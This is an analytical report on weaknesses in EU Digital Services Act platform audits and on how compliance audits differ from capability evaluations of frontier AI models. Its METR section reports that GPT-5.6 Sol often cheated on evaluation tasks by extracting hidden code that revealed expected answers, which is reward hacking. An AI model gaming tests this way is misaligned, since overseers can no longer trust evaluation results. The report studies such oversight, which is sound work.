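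Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that many auditors again withheld conclusions in 2026. KPMG did not assess TikTok's risk mitigation on the protection of minors, transparency or the tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating those areas. Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the online marketplace Shein, including some that concerned how Shein explains its recommender systems and lets users change them. Deloitte said that the information about the proceedings was confidential to the Commission and that it had been unable to obtain all of it.

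An investigation can last several years, and a court case may follow. If auditors wait for the final outcome, a platform may go through several annual audits without a conclusion on the duties that most concern the regulator. In December 2025, Albert noted that the Commission had not formally addressed this practice.

### Useful findings and disclosures

A Commission official took a more favourable view of the first round. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*, reports that he considered it by and large a success and said auditors had worked "diligently". He added that many companies were already correcting problems themselves. The Commission receives the full reports, which gave him an advantage over outside critics, but it was still analysing them when he spoke in early November 2024.

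Auditors found factual errors. Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to the company's internal data and got different figures from those in its published transparency report. Deloitte also found inaccuracies in the number of orders about illegal or unsafe products that Booking.com had reported receiving from national authorities. Someone without access to the companies' records could hardly have found either error.

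Some findings concerned more than figures and paperwork. In the second round, auditors gave one platform a negative conclusion on manipulative design because of its "infinite scroll", which keeps loading new content, and its time-limited promotional offers.

The audit of Pornhub is the clearest example of an auditor rejecting a platform's judgement about risk. Pornhub refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe alternatives and threaten the privacy of adult users. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and in 2026 found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still rejected site-wide age verification again in its latest risk assessment.

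The reports also contain benchmarks that platforms had not previously made public. They include Facebook's benchmarks for complaints and repeat offenders, and show that Facebook had not defined "undue delay" for notices from trusted flaggers. Deloitte found that platforms had interpreted the same terms differently and that some benchmarks varied significantly.

Publication allows others to challenge these choices. Holznagel, for example, calls Facebook's threshold of seven infringements surprisingly lenient. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the protection of minors do not accept self-declared age as sufficient age assurance. According to Scott and Jahangir, most companies compared their child protection measures with those guidelines in their 2026 risk assessments. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors a benchmark that the platforms did not write.

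### Audit conclusions and the Commission's findings

The auditors' conclusions can be checked against the Commission's own findings, though the Commission has made few so far. KPMG counted 15 investigations by January 2026. Only three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. The table also includes a later fine against AliExpress.

| Platform and duty | Auditor | Commission |
|---|---|---|
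| X: researchers' access to public data | FTI, 2024: compliant | Preliminary charges of a breach |
| X: transparency duties under investigation, including the public library of ads | BDO, 2025: no conclusion | Fine of €120 million in December 2025 |
| Facebook: mechanism for reporting illegal content | EY, 2024: no conclusion on three main provisions | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| Facebook and TikTok: researchers' access to public data | EY and KPMG, 2024: no conclusion | Preliminary findings of a breach |
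| AliExpress: measures against illegal and unsafe products | KPMG, 2024: no conclusion on risk mitigation; FTI, 2026: not shown to be sufficiently effective | Fine of €550 million, before Scott and Jahangir wrote about the 2026 audit |

According to the news report *EC finds Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA*, the Commission called Facebook's and TikTok's procedures for requesting data "burdensome" and made a preliminary finding that they often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The findings are not final, and the companies can still contest them.

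Only the first row shows a direct contradiction. Zornetta points out that FTI based its finding that researchers had adequate access to data on a review of X's internal processes, while the Commission's charges concerned the access researchers got in practice. FTI was the auditor most willing to criticise X on systemic risk, so even a critical auditor can reach a doubtful conclusion if it looks mainly at the company's processes.

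Three of the other rows have no audit conclusion to compare with the Commission's finding. The timing was especially awkward at X, where BDO's report appeared in late November 2025 and the fine followed on 5 December. By disclaiming a conclusion, the auditors avoided being wrong, but outsiders lost the best cases for judging the auditors' accuracy.

FTI and the Commission agree about AliExpress, but the audit gave no early warning because the Commission had already fined the company. AliExpress itself rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low". FTI's negative conclusions in 2024 on how X assesses and mitigates systemic risks would be a better test of whether audits give early warning, because FTI reached them before any Commission decision. In December 2025, the Commission was still investigating that part of the case.

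## Do the weaknesses of these audits come from their design or from vague duties?

The audit reports share several weaknesses: procedural checks on systemic risk, criteria taken from the platform, little hands-on testing, and no conclusions on matters the Commission is investigating. Researchers, auditors and platforms disagree about the cause, which matters for the remedy. If the DSA's duties are too vague, the Commission can issue guidance without changing the audit system, but clearer duties will not help much if the audit system is at fault.

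| Explanation | What the reports should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Vague duties: the DSA does not say how much risk is too much | The same auditor does better work on precise duties than on open ones, and audits improve once the Commission issues guidance |
| Audit design: the platform picks the auditor and supplies benchmarks, and no public body inspects the auditor's work | Auditors also make mistakes on precise duties, and conclusions change with the auditor even if the platform does not change |
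| Habits and skills of accounting firms | EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO behave alike, and auditors from outside the profession behave differently |
| Inexperience | The weaknesses fade in the second and third rounds without any change to the rules or the auditors |

These explanations can all be partly true, and there is little evidence to separate them. Only two of the original 19 services changed auditors in the second round. The Commission also tends to investigate compliance with the vaguest duties, so it is often hard to tell whether an auditor held back because a duty was vague or because an investigation was under way.

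### Precise and open duties under the same auditor

Article 34(3) requires platforms to keep the supporting documents of their risk assessments for at least three years and to give them to the authorities on request. An auditor can check this by asking for the documents. An auditor cannot so easily check whether a platform has met the basic duty to assess systemic risks under Article 34(1) or the duty to mitigate them under Article 35(1).

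Albert found that auditors' first-round conclusions on Article 34(3) were consistently positive, except in X's audit. The same auditors also reached mostly favourable conclusions on the open duties, but they did so by checking procedures. In effect, they replaced the open question of whether the platform had found its main risks with the more precise question of whether it had a documented process for finding them. This fits the vague-duties explanation. Auditors could still reach conclusions on vague duties, but the vagueness made those conclusions less informative.

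According to Holznagel's list, the provisions that EY and KPMG skipped at Facebook and TikTok include Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1) but not 34(3). The contrast looks sharper here, but it is little evidence about vagueness because the auditors gave the Commission's investigations as their reason for skipping the provisions.

A vague duty can also be easier to test than the audits suggest. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors sample content and analyse it for legal violations. Samples taken before and after moderation would show what users try to publish and what the platform lets through. Reviewers may disagree about what is illegal, and the results would not settle how much illegal content is too much. But the auditor would have measured one of the DSA's systemic risks rather than only reading the platform's account of it.

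Auditors also made doubtful judgements on fairly precise duties. Article 39 requires very large platforms to keep a public, searchable library of the ads they have shown, and lists the information it must contain. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) found that X complied with the duty to provide the library, although it noted that searching the library might be impractical and recommended changes such as letting users search several countries at once.

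The Commission took a stricter view. Its December 2025 fine covered the ad library, and X had 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing it, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. X had cited an independent audit in its defence, presumably FTI's, because BDO reached no conclusion on the library. In its decision, the European Commission (2026) considered that argument and still found a breach. FTI had seen at least part of the problem but treated it as room for improvement, so vague wording does not fully explain the audit's weakness.

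More strangely, FTI gave X a positive grade for a deadline that X had missed. The Commission designated X on 25 April 2023, which gave it four months to complete its first risk assessment, but X did not finish until September. FTI wrote that X was "non-compliant with this obligation" but still concluded "positive with comments", a grade that the delegated regulation reserves for platforms that complied. A deadline is about as precise as a duty can be, so vagueness does not explain the grade. DSA audits have no public inspector who could have questioned it.

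### Different auditors on the same duty

FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach a negative conclusion on Article 35(1), mainly because X could not show that its measures worked. X judged their effectiveness by the amount of prohibited content that users reported after its own systems had missed it, and FTI found no other metric in use. The risk scores were also hard to follow. For illegal sales, X listed five risks and five controls without connecting the controls to particular risks, then halved its risk score.

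FTI did not need an official threshold for acceptable risk to make these objections. It asked for evidence that the measures reduced risk, and any other auditor could have done the same. Vague duties therefore cannot fully explain why EY, KPMG and Deloitte were milder. But X may have been less compliant than other platforms, as Holznagel acknowledges, and a single FTI audit in the first round is not enough to tell whether the difference came from the auditor or the platform.

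FTI Consulting was not always stricter than the accounting firms. X's system for ordering replies to posts lacked the profiling-free option that Article 38 requires until 9 August 2024, two weeks before the year-long audit period ended. FTI could not test the new option properly but still concluded "positive with comments". EY had treated a similar gap in Facebook Dating as a failure, although Meta had already fixed it.

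FTI's audit had the same weakness on criteria. For each duty on systemic risk, the criteria section of its report lists sources of evidence, such as interviews and internal documents, but no benchmark. The report defines reasonable assurance as a level of comfort "considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved", which sounds less demanding than the "high but not absolute" level in the delegated regulation. Holistic AI, the other first-round auditor from outside the large accounting networks, found Wikipedia fully compliant, so auditors from other professions are not necessarily stricter.

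Nor do accounting firms all work in the same way, or even consistently within one firm. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compared how auditors checked the DSA's rules on recommender systems. EY audited four of the platforms he discusses:

| Platform | What EY did, according to Chapman | What "directly and easily accessible" settings meant |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Looked at the description of the system and a sample of changes | Entry points that are intuitive, reliable and easy to find |
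| Pinterest | Examined model documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters | A pop-up where the recommendations appear, reachable with one click |
| Snapchat | Took a sample of recommender systems and checked whether the company had tested and approved them under its own policies | Tools available to all users |
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | No definition given |

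Chapman considers EY's YouTube test the most robust. EY did less at Facebook under the same DSA duty, probably because each platform supplied its own definitions and no common standard specified which test to use. The platforms' technology may require different methods, but this is a less likely explanation. Lack of skill does not explain the difference, because EY could evidently do the YouTube test.

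The accounting firms behave alike in two respects. They refuse to reach conclusions during Commission investigations, following guidance from their own industry group, and they divide responsibilities with the platforms in similar ways. In BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), X is responsible for "making interpretations" and developing benchmarks, much as Meta was in EY's audit. BDO worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance on matters other than company accounts, while FTI cited standards for auditing information systems.

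### X and its two auditors

FTI audited X between March and August 2024, while the Commission was already investigating the platform. FTI asked several times for the documents supporting X's risk assessment, but X did not provide them. FTI also could not interview the experts it needed to examine X's risk controls, and some of the evidence it received was redacted.

In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X accepted many of FTI's narrower recommendations. For example, it fixed a misdirected contact page and promised to add missing information to its next transparency report. It refused the main recommendations on systemic risk. On Article 34(2), which lists the factors a risk assessment must consider, X argued that the law's meaning was uncertain and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision.

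X also refused to introduce stronger age checks. FTI had given it a negative conclusion on Article 28(1), which requires appropriate measures to protect minors, because X generally accepted whatever age users entered. X replied that minors were a very small share of its users, that the article was broadly drafted, and that it would wait for the Commission's guidelines.

X then replaced FTI with BDO, whose audit covered the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO counted 75 applicable duties. It did not reach a conclusion on ten of them because of the Commission's investigation. Another 14 had not been triggered during the period, so BDO assessed only how X had designed its processes for them. Its conclusions on the remaining 51 were all "positive" or "positive with comments".

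| Duty | FTI, 2024 | X's response to FTI | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1): transparency report | Negative | Promised changes | Positive |
| Article 28(1): protection of minors | Negative | Refused, pending guidelines | Positive |
| Article 34(1): risk assessment | Positive with comments | Completed the next one on time | No conclusion |
| Article 34(2): factors to consider | Negative | Refused, pending the Commission's decision | No conclusion |
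| Article 34(3): keeping documents | No conclusion | Said it stored its risk assessments in a dedicated folder | Positive |
| Article 35(1): risk mitigation | Negative | Refused | No conclusion |

The three "positive" entries for BDO are inferred from X's response to the second audit (X, 2025), which lists all the duties on which BDO concluded "positive with comments". Articles 15(1), 28(1) and 34(3) are not on that list, and BDO gave no negative conclusions on individual duties. BDO made no recommendations, whereas X's response to FTI has more than 30 entries.

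The change on Article 28(1) is the most revealing. The Commission was not investigating X under this article, so BDO had no reason to withhold a conclusion. The wording of the duty had not changed, and the audit period ended before the Commission issued its guidelines. X had rejected FTI's recommendations, though it may have introduced other protections in the meantime. BDO may also have had good reasons to disagree with FTI. But if X's protections stayed roughly the same, the result depended on which firm did the audit.

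The conclusions on systemic risk also disappeared when X changed auditors, both because the industry's guidance led BDO to withhold them and because Article 37 allowed X to choose a firm that followed this guidance. Albert notes that X could have expected BDO to withhold them, but that does not prove that X changed auditors for this reason. The DSA does not require a platform to keep its auditor, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change theirs periodically to protect independence. Pornhub also appears to have kept FTI after a negative conclusion on the protection of minors.

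X's refusals may not have broken the audit rules either. X gave its reasons, as the rules require, and BDO apparently found that X had followed the rules on responding to an audit. An auditor's finding therefore has little force if the platform can reject it, hire another auditor and receive no conclusion the following year. Clearer duties would make such refusals harder to justify but would not prevent them.

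### AliExpress: from no conclusion to a negative one

AliExpress moved in the opposite direction. In the platform's first audit, KPMG gave no conclusion on assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Albert reports that AliExpress had changed auditors by the second round but does not name the new one. In the third round, according to Scott and Jahangir, FTI concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its safeguards against illegal, unsafe or fake goods worked well enough.

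| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2024 | The Commission opens an investigation into AliExpress |
| Late 2024 | AliExpress publishes KPMG's audit, without conclusions on systemic risk |
| 18 June 2025 | The Commission accepts commitments from AliExpress on part of the case |
| Late 2025 | AliExpress publishes its second audit, by a new auditor |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission fines AliExpress €550 million |
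| Late 2026 | AliExpress publishes FTI's negative finding |

CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* gives the opening date, and the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the date of the fine.

Timing, and not just a greater willingness to criticise its client, may explain why FTI reached a harsher conclusion than KPMG. By the time AliExpress published FTI's report, the Commission had already found a breach, and FTI could also draw on new evidence. According to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*, the 2025 commitments require AliExpress to monitor whether its measures work and make the results available for audits. AliExpress also reports to an independent trustee. KPMG had neither source in 2024 and might have reached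 FTI's conclusion in 2026.

KPMG could still have done more in 2024. Among other problems, the Commission found that traders could get around product checks by putting goods in the wrong category, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record 550 million* (2026). An auditor could test for this by submitting a few deliberately miscategorised products or checking a sample of existing listings. The Commission took the DSA's novelty into account when it set the fine, which supports the view that platforms, and by extension their auditors, were still learning what the law required, but an auditor doesn't need years of practice to run these tests.

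The AliExpress case also weakens the suspicion that platforms change auditors only to get easier treatment, because AliExpress ended up with the firm that X had dropped after critical findings. But there are only two cases, and in both the conclusions were missing because of an investigation, so it would be unwise to generalise from either.

### Child protection before and after the Commission's guidelines

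The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the protection of minors offer the best test of whether vague duties explain the audits' weaknesses, because they gave auditors and platforms an official reading of Article 28(1). If vagueness was the main problem, audits of this duty should have become more consistent and more demanding in 2026.

The clearest effect so far is on the platforms' own risk assessments, most of which now refer to the guidelines. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" them, and Snapchat added the risks of under-13s accessing the service and of criminals recruiting children.

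X may be an exception. Scott and Jahangir's index of topics in the 2026 filings of 12 companies or services shows no passage from X on the guidelines. The index relies on a text search that can miss differently worded passages, but if it is right, X did not discuss the guidelines that it said in 2024 it was waiting for.

There is less evidence that the guidelines affected the auditors' conclusions. FTI reached the same negative conclusion on Pornhub before and after the guidelines, though they may have made that conclusion easier to defend. KPMG still withheld its conclusion on TikTok because of ongoing investigations. Guidance can clarify what an auditor should look for, but it does not help if the auditor declines to reach a conclusion.

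This evidence is preliminary. Several 2026 reports were still missing on 1 December, the guidelines are not binding, and regulators and the public were paying more attention to child safety in the same period. A better test would compare audits of platforms that were not under investigation and kept the same auditor in both years. If those auditors now test age checks that they previously accepted on paper, that would show that guidance works.

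X's first audit suggests that auditors do not always need to wait for guidance. In 2024, the auditor, FTI, decided on its own that relying on self-declared age was inadequate. The Commission's guidelines took the same position a year later.

### Should auditors interpret the law?

Holznagel would like auditors to make such judgements routinely. He accepts that their conclusions would become more subjective and compares auditors to courts of first instance, which sometimes reach different decisions on the same legal question. He considers this an advantage because, if auditors, platforms, regulators and civil society groups all have to say what a duty requires, their disagreements can gradually lead to a shared understanding.

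Critics can reply that this would leave private firms to set public standards. Parties can appeal a court's decision, and they do not choose or pay the judge. An auditor does not have a court's public authority. Its reading of the law could, for instance, decide how a platform treats millions of people's posts, even though no legislature, regulator or court had approved that reading.

X's dispute with FTI shows that this is a practical concern. FTI recommended several frameworks for age checks, including the industry standard IEEE 2089.1. X objected that the standard allows companies to collect extra personal data, such as biometric information, whereas the DSA does not oblige platforms to process additional data to determine whether a user is a minor. It also argued that an audit was the wrong place to turn such a standard into a legal duty. X had an interest in making this argument, but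 its point about privacy is reasonable. An auditor that knows a lot about security may give too little weight to other rights.

Still, a private company already interprets the law. If the auditor does not decide what "frequently" or "easily accessible" means, the platform does, and it has more to gain from a lenient answer. TikTok even redacted its definition of "directly and easily accessible" from its published audit report. Holznagel's approach would at least add a second opinion, which would not bind the Commission or the courts.

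Auditors can also point out questions they should not settle alone. FTI noticed that when X confirms a post is illegal in one EU country, it does not check whether the post is illegal in others. A wider check might conflict with X's other duties, so FTI wrote that the Commission needed to clarify what it expected.

It would probably be better for auditors to state their interpretation openly and for the Commission to correct it where necessary. This works only if the Commission responds. Chapman wants regulators, platforms and civil society groups to agree on key definitions and minimum standards of evidence. Sekwenz and colleagues also see a need for standards, and for someone to audit the auditors. Common standards would leave private firms fewer questions to decide, though new services and risks would always raise some.

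### Which explanation accounts for which weakness

Vague duties best explain why audits of systemic risk focus on procedure. Without a threshold for acceptable risk, it is safer for an auditor to check documents than to judge results. But vagueness does not fully excuse this approach, because the auditor FTI asked for evidence of effectiveness under the same law.

Audit design is the main cause of the borrowed criteria, the uneven testing and the ease with which X could replace a critical auditor. The lack of inspections and detailed standards also helps explain why FTI's grades did not always match its findings. More precise duties would not fix most of these problems.

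Most of the cases in which auditors reached no conclusion during an investigation are due to the habits of accounting firms. FTI reached conclusions on X under the same rules, so the DSA alone does not explain these cases. The Commission is also partly responsible because it had not formally objected to this practice by the end of 2025.

Inexperience is the weakest explanation for the audits' shortcomings. It fits some of the platforms' early failures, such as X's late risk assessment, since X completed the next year's on time. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) shows a fall in negative conclusions in the second round, and growing experience may explain part of it. But X's change of auditors also contributed to the fall, because FTI had issued at least four negative conclusions and BDO issued none. Auditors were also still withholding conclusions in the third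 round, when most of them had two years of practice.

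## How does auditing compliance differ from evaluating what a model can do?

The platform audits were most useful when auditors had something definite to check, such as a figure in a transparency report, and least informative about whether a measure worked. Evaluators of AI models spend most of their time on that second kind of question, such as whether a model can find flaws in software or whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. Their work also has difficulties of its own that better audit rules would not remove.

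| | Compliance audit | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The firm did what a rule or its own commitment required | The model can, or cannot, do something under given conditions |
| Criterion | A duty, standard or policy that exists before the check | A measured scale, on which someone has to choose the level that counts as dangerous |
| Evidence | Records, interviews, internal controls, samples of past cases | The model's results on tasks that evaluators give it |
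| Skills | Law, sampling, internal controls | Machine learning, experimental design, knowledge of the dangerous field, such as virology |
| How soon the result expires | It stays valid for the audited period but is weaker evidence about the next one | It can mislead as soon as the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards |
| Typical error | Approving a procedure that does little to reduce harm | Missing an ability that better testing would have revealed |

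If an audit correctly finds that a platform confirmed every notice promptly in 2025, that finding stays true whatever the platform does in 2026. An evaluation also remains true of the model version tested, but people use it to judge the product on sale, which may have changed since. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that findings can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them.

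The two activities overlap because an auditor may take measurements, for example by sending a platform 60 test notices, and an evaluator may apply a criterion, for example by comparing a score with a developer's danger threshold.

### One claim about biological weapons

If a developer claims that its model gives novices no serious help with a biological weapon, someone has to define "novices" and "serious help" before anyone can check the claim. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains one possible definition. Its threshold concerns models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

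The word "model" also needs defining. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards to reduce that risk. For models like these, a developer would have to make the claim about the model and its safeguards together.

A compliance auditor would turn the claim into questions about what the developer did:

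- Did it run the biological tests its framework requires, and did it finish them before release?
- Did it test the version that it then released?
- Did the person with authority to approve the release see the results?
- Did the safeguards run on every route by which people could reach the model?

If all the answers are yes, the auditor can conclude that the developer followed its procedure for assessing and limiting biological risk, but not that the model gives novices no serious help, because the procedure may include poor tests.

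An evaluator would test the model directly, with the safeguards on and off. After four weeks with a given kind of access, the evaluator might report finding no sign that the model made novices much more successful at certain laboratory tasks. This finding is closer to the original claim, but it covers only the tested version and tasks. The evaluator would not normally know whether the company will keep the safeguards running next month.

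### How an evaluator gets from a task to a risk

A capability evaluation has roughly five steps, and an error in any of them can change the conclusion.

1. **Threat model.** The evaluator describes who might cause the harm, how, and what currently stops them. Anthropic separates novices who want a known type of weapon from well-funded teams that want to develop a new one. The two groups lack different things, so they need different tests.
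2. **Tasks.** Nobody can ethically test the claim by having novices build a weapon. Evaluators use safer substitutes, such as questions about why a harmless laboratory procedure failed. If the real obstacle is hands-on skill, a model could do very well on written questions without helping a novice much.
3. **Elicitation.** The evaluator tries to draw out the model's best performance. Common techniques include asking it to reason step by step, giving it several attempts and keeping the best one, and providing useful software. Evaluators also test versions without safeguards, to see what would happen if the safeguards failed.
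4. **Scoring.** Someone has to decide what counts as a success and what to compare it with. If 20% of novices complete a task with an ordinary search engine and 30% do so with the model, the model has added 10 percentage points. Whether that is "serious" help is a separate judgement.
5. **Inference to risk.** The evaluator, or more often the developer, combines the score with other evidence. One of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, for example, moves from a description of the threat to the models' capabilities, then to the company's safeguards and an overall assessment of the risk.

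The last step depends heavily on where the developer puts the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new types of weapon used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Since May 2026 it has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may provide significant help but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says it made the change because the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about, which may well be right, but the same test results could have led to a different conclusion under the old wording. Platforms that supply their own benchmarks to DSA auditors have a similar influence on the auditors' conclusions.

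### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

One clear success is usually enough to show that a model can do a task. Failures are much harder to interpret.

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on a dangerous task 60 times and it never succeeds. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, which is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The evaluator can therefore rule out success rates above roughly 5% at that confidence level, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of runs approximates this limit (3 ÷ 60 = 5%).

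| True success rate | Chance of no success in 60 runs | Chance of no success in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 74% |

A model that succeeds 2% of the time would therefore pass this test with no successes almost one time in three. Such a low rate can still matter, because a user can try again. In 50 independent attempts, that model would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts help an expert more than a novice, who might not recognise the one good answer among the bad ones.

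The 5% limit also holds only if the 60 runs are independent. If the evaluator used ten tasks and ran each six times, the model may have failed each task for the same reason every time. In the worst case, there are only ten independent observations, and the upper limit rises to about 26%.

More runs can't fix a flawed test. If the evaluator used weak prompts or gave the model the wrong tools, 3,000 failures would mostly show that those prompts or tools do not work. Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

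A platform auditor who sends 60 notices and gets a prompt confirmation each time also cannot rule out a failure rate just under 5%. But the notices are real examples of what the duty covers, and an auditor might reasonably treat a few late confirmations as immaterial. In the biological case, the tasks are only proxies for the real activity, and a success rate of 2% could be unacceptable.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

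Even a success can be ambiguous, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's "50% time horizon". eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself can keep working.

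GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
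| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method has drawbacks. Counting a found hidden answer as a failure may understate what the model can do, since finding it takes some skill, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts avoids that choice, but it deprived METR of data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

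METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well be sound, but METR did not reach it by measuring the ability and finding it below a limit. An auditor who checked METR's work against its standard method could confirm that 11.3 hours was the correct result under that method, but the audit would not establish whether the method was right for this model.

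This was an extreme case, since the two higher estimates are beyond the range in which METR's tasks work well. Not every capability measurement is this unstable. But regulators are most interested in the newest models, which are also the most likely to exceed the range of existing tests.

The evaluation also differed from a DSA audit in its legal basis. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

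### What each check misses without the other

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discloses a failure that evaluators would have been unlikely to find by testing the model. According to The Next Web, the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests and answers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging.

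Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that it is now more likely that similar problems exist that it does not know about.

An evaluator who tested the public product would probably have found the classifiers working. A compliance auditor could have found the gap by listing every route to the model and checking whether the classifiers ran on each one. The auditor would have had to compile that list independently, because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms in its February 2026 Risk Report.

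Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a correct finding about one part of a company as if it described the whole. They give four ways in which this happens:

- The company has other, riskier models or internal versions that nobody tested.
- It changes a filter, tool or other setting after the test.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous in combination.
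- The public product is secure, but thieves can steal the underlying model and run it without safeguards.

An audit that only looks at procedure can go wrong in the opposite way. Anthropic's (2026) public record of changes to its policy includes an October 2024 review of how well the company had followed the first version. One round of evaluations was three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. An auditor could find the delay just by checking dates, but it had little effect on safety and, by Anthropic's account, gave staff time to improve the tests. The missing techniques could have made a model look less capable than it was, although Anthropic thought this risk was low. An auditor without technical knowledge could easily have criticised the delay and overlooked the more important problem.

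Researchers have been slow to connect the two approaches. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and describes separate lines of research on "process audits", which examine a company's governance, and "technology-oriented audits", which examine the AI system. The paper presents a method that combines both and tries it on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance. It does not claim to have shown that better processes cause better outcomes, which would take long-term studies. This is a significant gap in the case for compliance audits, because auditing procedures is much less useful if good procedures do not lead to safer models.

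### Reviews of whether developers follow their own frameworks

The simplest way to apply audit methods to AI developers is to check whether they keep their own promises. Most leading developers have published a safety framework that sets out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do about them. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of review that an outsider can carry out. A **compliance review** examines whether the company follows its framework, while an **adequacy review** examines whether following it would be enough to control the risks.

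They describe three ways to assess compliance. Suppose a framework contains the promise "we will test for biological risks before release":

- The reviewer can apply the sentence as it stands. This is cheap but leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement.
- The reviewer can translate it into specific controls, for example that every release form must include a signed test result with an earlier date. This makes reviews more consistent, but a company could meet the control with a poor test.
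- The reviewer can rate how mature the testing process is, from improvised to well established, and compare it with a target level. This captures more than a yes-or-no check, although two reviewers may rate the same process differently.

None of these methods works well if the framework is vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares the safety practices of AI companies, recommends that Google DeepMind make its thresholds measurable and establish an independent audit. The audit would be much more useful if the thresholds were measurable.

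Anthropic has committed to both kinds of review. About once a year, it will commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments. It says this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A separate external review examines the reasoning in its risk reports, but this is required only if a report both covers a model above the company's threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's oversight bodies, can also request this second review.

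A compliance check would miss some of what METR (2026) found in its assessment, published in May, of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because later evidence, including its own evaluations, supported it. An ordinary auditor could have found the miscounted answer, but it took knowledge of AI research to see that even a correctly counted survey would not have supported the conclusion.

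A compliance review also does not control what the company chooses to promise. Since its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy has separated the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following on its own. A reviewer of Anthropic's compliance would check only the commitments. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security. An accurate review can also do this if readers mistake compliance with a weak framework for safety.

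### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a more complete combination. Their "frontier AI audits" would verify a developer's claims and also compare its systems and practices with outside standards. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident readers can be in the result:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors take on trust | What they can detect | What they can still miss |
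|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, with safeguards on or off | Most of the company's statements | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
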